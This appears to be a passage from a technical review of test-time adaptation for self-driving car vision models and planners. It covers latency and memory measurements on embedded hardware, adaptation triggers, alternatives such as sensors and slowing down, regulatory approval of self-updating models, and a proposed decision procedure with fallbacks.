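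*Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) measured both parts of the delay for image classifiers on a desktop GPU. An ordinary ResNet-50 took 38.7 milliseconds to classify a batch of 64 images. Tent produced its predictions after 41.1 milliseconds, then took another 56.1 milliseconds to update the model. AdaBN, which only recomputes the normalisation statistics, took 41.1 milliseconds in total.

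### When the stream doesn't wait

Most adaptation benchmarks wait for the model to finish updating before supplying the next image. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) instead supplies images as fast as the unadapted model can process them. A method that is three times slower can adapt only to every third batch, and the most recently adapted model classifies the others. Sreeram and colleagues use a stricter test, in which only one model can run at a time and any batch it misses receives no credit.

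The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The first column comes from Alfarra and colleagues. Sreeram and colleagues got nearly the same results without a time limit.

| Method | No time limit | Latest model covers missed batches | Missed batches earn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.2% |
| AdaBN | 31.5% | 31.5% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 42.7% | 38.4% | 16.6% |
| SAR | 43.8% | 36.6% | 7.8% |

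SAR is the best of the four with no time limit but the worst under the strictest rule, because it processes only 20.6% of the batches. Tent processes 41.2%. To match the unadapted model's accuracy of 18.2%, it would need 44% accuracy on the batches it processes (18.2 / 0.412), but it reaches only 40.3%.

A car falls somewhere between the two rules. Missing a frame is not a total loss, because the car can keep following the previous plan, which extends several seconds ahead. But Alfarra and colleagues assume that a second copy of the planner can run without taking processor time from the first, which isn't possible in a car with one processor. The sensible priority is to plan on every frame and skip updates when time runs out.

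The slower methods become competitive again when there is spare computing capacity. When ordinary inference used only a quarter of the time between batches, Sreeram and colleagues' ranking of methods was almost the same as with no time limit (a rank correlation of 0.97). In a 10-hertz loop, the planner would have to run in 25 milliseconds to leave that much spare time.

Ji and colleagues built a CARLA simulation that keeps running while the model computes. Raising the model's speed from 1 to 20 frames per second improved its driving score by about 20%. Testing P²-TTA in the same way would show whether it keeps its gain in Bench2Drive when the delay it causes is included.

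### Measurements on embedded hardware

The best evidence that adaptation can run in real time on a vehicle computer comes from lane detection. In *Real-Time Fully Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Bhardwaj, Wan and colleagues (2023) ran their method on a Jetson Orin, NVIDIA's embedded computer for robots and vehicles. The method detects the lanes in a 1280 × 720 image, makes a Tent-style update, and uses the updated model for the next image. With a ResNet-18, the whole cycle met a 33.3-millisecond deadline at the computer's 60-watt setting. At 50 watts, it met only a 55.5-millisecond deadline.

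Average accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 92.9% for a slower method that retrains the whole network on labelled simulator images and takes more than an hour per pass through the data. The tests covered adaptation from simulated to real images, not to fog or noise, and used a lane detector, which is much smaller than an end-to-end planner.

Large planners are far too slow on similar hardware even without adaptation. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) reports that two driving models, SimWAM and DriveWAM, took 1.7 and 5.1 seconds per plan on a vehicle-mounted Jetson AGX Orin. A faster sampling method reduced this to 0.87 and 3.7 seconds, still at least eight times the 0.1 seconds available at 10 hertz.

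Some techniques that speed up planners also make adaptation harder. Ji and colleagues cut latency more than sixfold and energy per frame to about a fifth by removing modules, storing numbers as 8-bit integers and compiling the model for the hardware. The compilation includes *constant folding*, which computes operations on fixed parameters in advance. This can merge a batch-normalisation layer into the layer before it, leaving no separate scale and shift to adjust. A compiled model also normally lacks the backward pass that gradient updates require.

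Memory can be a tighter limit than time. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) compares methods on the Jetson Orin Nano, whose processor and GPU share 7.3 gigabytes. Every method that uses only forward passes fitted, peaking at 1.75 gigabytes or less, but none of the four gradient methods fitted at the standard batch size. A retry of Tent with 32 images used up the shared memory and forced the whole board to restart. A car would use fewer but larger images, so this result doesn't rule out gradient updates. But an adaptation process needs its own memory limit, because a failed update could otherwise shut down the planner as well.

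QuAR, the same study's method, takes a single forward pass to correct a model that uses low-precision numbers. It added only 7% to the time per image, so it may suit compressed models better than Tent.

### Adapting only when conditions change

A car could save most of this time by adapting only when its images change. *When to Adapt* (2026) describes a test on a Spot robot with a Jetson AGX Orin. The robot's segmentation model adapts by loading and merging stored weights. Doing this on every frame slowed the large model from 2.6 to 1.1 frames per second at full power. Over 2,735 frames, a trigger based on changes in the images reduced the number of adaptations to 12, which took 7 seconds in total, compared with 25 minutes for adapting on every frame.

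The cheapest trigger is a running average of the model's entropy, which needs no extra pass through the network. Ma, Kwon and Ma (2025), in *EmbodiTTA*, start an update when

Eₜ = 0.995 × Eₜ₋₁ + 0.005 × current entropy

rises a set amount above the level recorded after the last adaptation. On a Jetson Orin Nano, their full method reduced latency by up to 6.7 times and energy use by 47% compared with methods that adapt continually. Their tests included segmentation of driving scenes from SHIFT.

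An average this slow would be late to detect sudden fog. If the threshold is a third of the way from the old entropy level to the new one, the average takes 81 frames to reach it, or eight seconds at 10 hertz. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car would travel 135 metres in that time. Lowering the weight on past frames would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. The trigger would also miss a fault that leaves the model confident in a wrong answer.

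### Alternatives to adaptation

*Training with corrupted images* adds no time per frame, but it requires retraining the model. In Schneider and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet-C, adaptation still helped after this kind of training. Recomputing the normalisation statistics reduced the relative error of a ResNet-50 trained with strong image alterations from 53.6% to 45.4%. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error of 62.2% with the same adaptation.

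Robust training therefore helped more than adaptation, and combining them helped most. But adaptation reduced the robust model's error by only 8.2 points, compared with 14.5 for the ordinary model. Fang and colleagues did not include a planner trained on corrupted images, so their results may overstate how much adaptation would help a manufacturer that already trains for bad weather.

*Stronger pre-training* is similar because the extra work also happens before release. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, recomputing statistics barely improved models with stronger pre-training. No equivalent comparison exists for the planners discussed here.

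*Image restoration* cleans up the image and leaves the model unchanged. DDA, one of the methods that Alfarra and colleagues timed, uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise over many steps. DDA was 810 times slower than the image stream, so at 10 images per second, the car would drive for 81 seconds while DDA restored one frame. Simpler filters are much faster, but if fog has completely hidden a cyclist, any kind of restoration can produce a convincing image of an empty road.

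*Lidar and radar* cost money and use power, but they provide new information, which adaptation and restoration cannot, so they are the better remedy when a camera fails. Fog affects lidar too, because it scatters the light, whereas radar works well in fog but gives a coarser picture. The planner must be trained to rely less on a faulty sensor.

Discarding the bad part of an image is difficult because an abnormal area can still contain useful information about a road user. Wang and colleagues took features from a collaborator with foggy or blurred images and removed the areas that differed most from normal. In all 24 comparisons, detection was worse than when they removed the same number of areas at random.

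*Slowing down* works for any fault that shortens the distance at which the car can detect an obstacle, and needs no knowledge of the cause. The safe speed v satisfies

v × t + v² / (2a) = detection distance,

where t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car that can detect a stopped van at 80 metres can drive at 101 kilometres per hour. If fog halves the distance to 40 metres, the limit falls to 69.

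Choosing a safe speed is difficult because the car must estimate its current detection distance, and NHTSA's investigation concerns a system that allegedly fails to detect when its view has degraded. Slowing down can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard or stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Even so, a reliable measure of visibility would be useful whether or not the car adapts, so it should come first.

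### Approving a model that changes

Approval normally depends on the tested model being the same as the one in customers' cars. This holds for AgentNorm, which carries nothing over between frames, so the same images always produce the same result. With P²-TTA, the result also depends on every frame since the last reset. Testers therefore have to evaluate whole drives, and two cars that left the factory with identical weights may respond differently to the same pedestrian.

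Limiting how much adaptation can change the model helps, but it can't make it possible to test every model that could result. P²-TTA adjusts 7,680 parameters in SparseDrive. Even if each could take only two values, there would be 2⁷⁶⁸⁰ possible models. A small change in the weights can also cause a large change in the plan, because the planner may switch from one candidate path to another.

UN Regulation No. 156, on vehicle software updates, requires manufacturers to track approved software versions and assess whether an update affects an approved system. It was written for updates that a manufacturer releases as packages. A car that changes its own weights ten times a second has no version number that describes its current model. One solution might be to approve the source weights together with the update algorithm and its limits.

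EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, also requires manufacturers to report safety-relevant events after approval. To investigate such an event, they would need to reconstruct the model's weights at the time it occurred. Storing SparseDrive's adapted parameters for every frame at 10 hertz would take about 1.1 gigabytes per hour, so keeping this record is practical.

The EU AI Act (2024) applies to cars mainly indirectly. It leaves approval to the existing vehicle rules, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adds to those rules. One of these requirements, in Article 15, is that developers of systems that continue to learn in service must reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". This description fits self-training on pseudo-labels, and also P²-TTA's motion loss when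 the model itself is steering.

Article 43 of the Act offers a possible model for approval, though vehicle rules don't have to take it into account. Under this article, changes to a learning system don't count as a substantial modification if they were documented and "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment". A fixed update algorithm with tested limits might meet this standard more easily than unrestricted learning.

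ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a voluntary specification for AI safety in road vehicles, calls for developers to support their safety claims with a documented argument. For an adaptive planner, this argument would have to cover the update process as well as the source model.

### A decision procedure

The procedure below combines safeguards from several studies. None of the studies discussed here has tested it as a whole.

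| Step | Action | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the fault | Adapt only to degraded images, not missing ones | Triggers tested on classification and segmentation, not on planners |
| 2. Check the feedback | Don't use observed motion if wheel-speed and position data disagree | Harm from bad feedback measured on UniAD; the check is untested |
| 3. Adapt within limits | Cap each change, reject bad updates and limit the distance from the source weights | Caps and rejection tested on planners; a fixed limit from the source is not |
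| 4. Compare with the frozen model | Run the source model on some of the same frames | Untested on planners |
| 5. Revert or fall back | Restore the source model, then slow down, alert the driver or stop safely | Resets tested on classifiers and between nuScenes scenes; the full sequence is untested |

Wang and colleagues measured a signal that may be useful for the first step, the average distance between a collaborator's features and their normal values. It rose from 0.36 on clean images to between 0.54 and 0.63 as the corruption became more severe. But it rose for blocked cameras, where recomputing the statistics did not help, as well as for fog, blur and brightness. The system therefore also needs direct checks for black, frozen or partly covered images. When images are missing, it should go straight to the fallback, because adaptation increased SparseDrive's collisions in those tests.

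The fourth step addresses a limitation of P²-TTA, which compares each update only with the previous weights. The model can gradually become worse than the frozen source model even if every update passes this check, because each check uses a different half-second of driving. Suppose the adapted model predicts the car's motion 5 centimetres more accurately than the frozen model on average over 20 frames, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. The standard error is 20 / √20, or 4.5 centimetres, so the improvement could easily be chance. Over 100 frames, the standard error falls to 2 centimetres, although the real uncertainty is larger because neighbouring frames are similar.

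Running the frozen SparseDrive on every fifth frame would add about 22 milliseconds per frame on average. Collecting 100 comparisons would take 50 seconds, which is too slow to catch a sudden failure, so the system still needs an immediate check for large jumps in the plan.

The comparison is also biased when the adapted model is steering, because the car's motion then follows that model's plans. Letting the frozen model steer reverses the bias, but then the motion loss trains the adapted model to imitate a planner impaired by the fog. The best time to adapt may be while a human is driving. The observed motion then comes from someone responding to the actual road, as in nuScenes, and the adapted model can be tested before it controls the car. This would suit a driver-assistance system, but not a driverless car.

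Reverting must restore the normalisation statistics as well as the learned weights. Sreeram and colleagues stopped each method after one second of extra computing time and then froze the model. Tent's accuracy fell from 32.1% during adaptation to 0.1% afterwards, because the frozen model relied on statistics from too few batches. SHOT-IM, which keeps the source statistics, stayed at 32.2%. So a car that pauses adaptation to save time shouldn't automatically keep the state from the last update.
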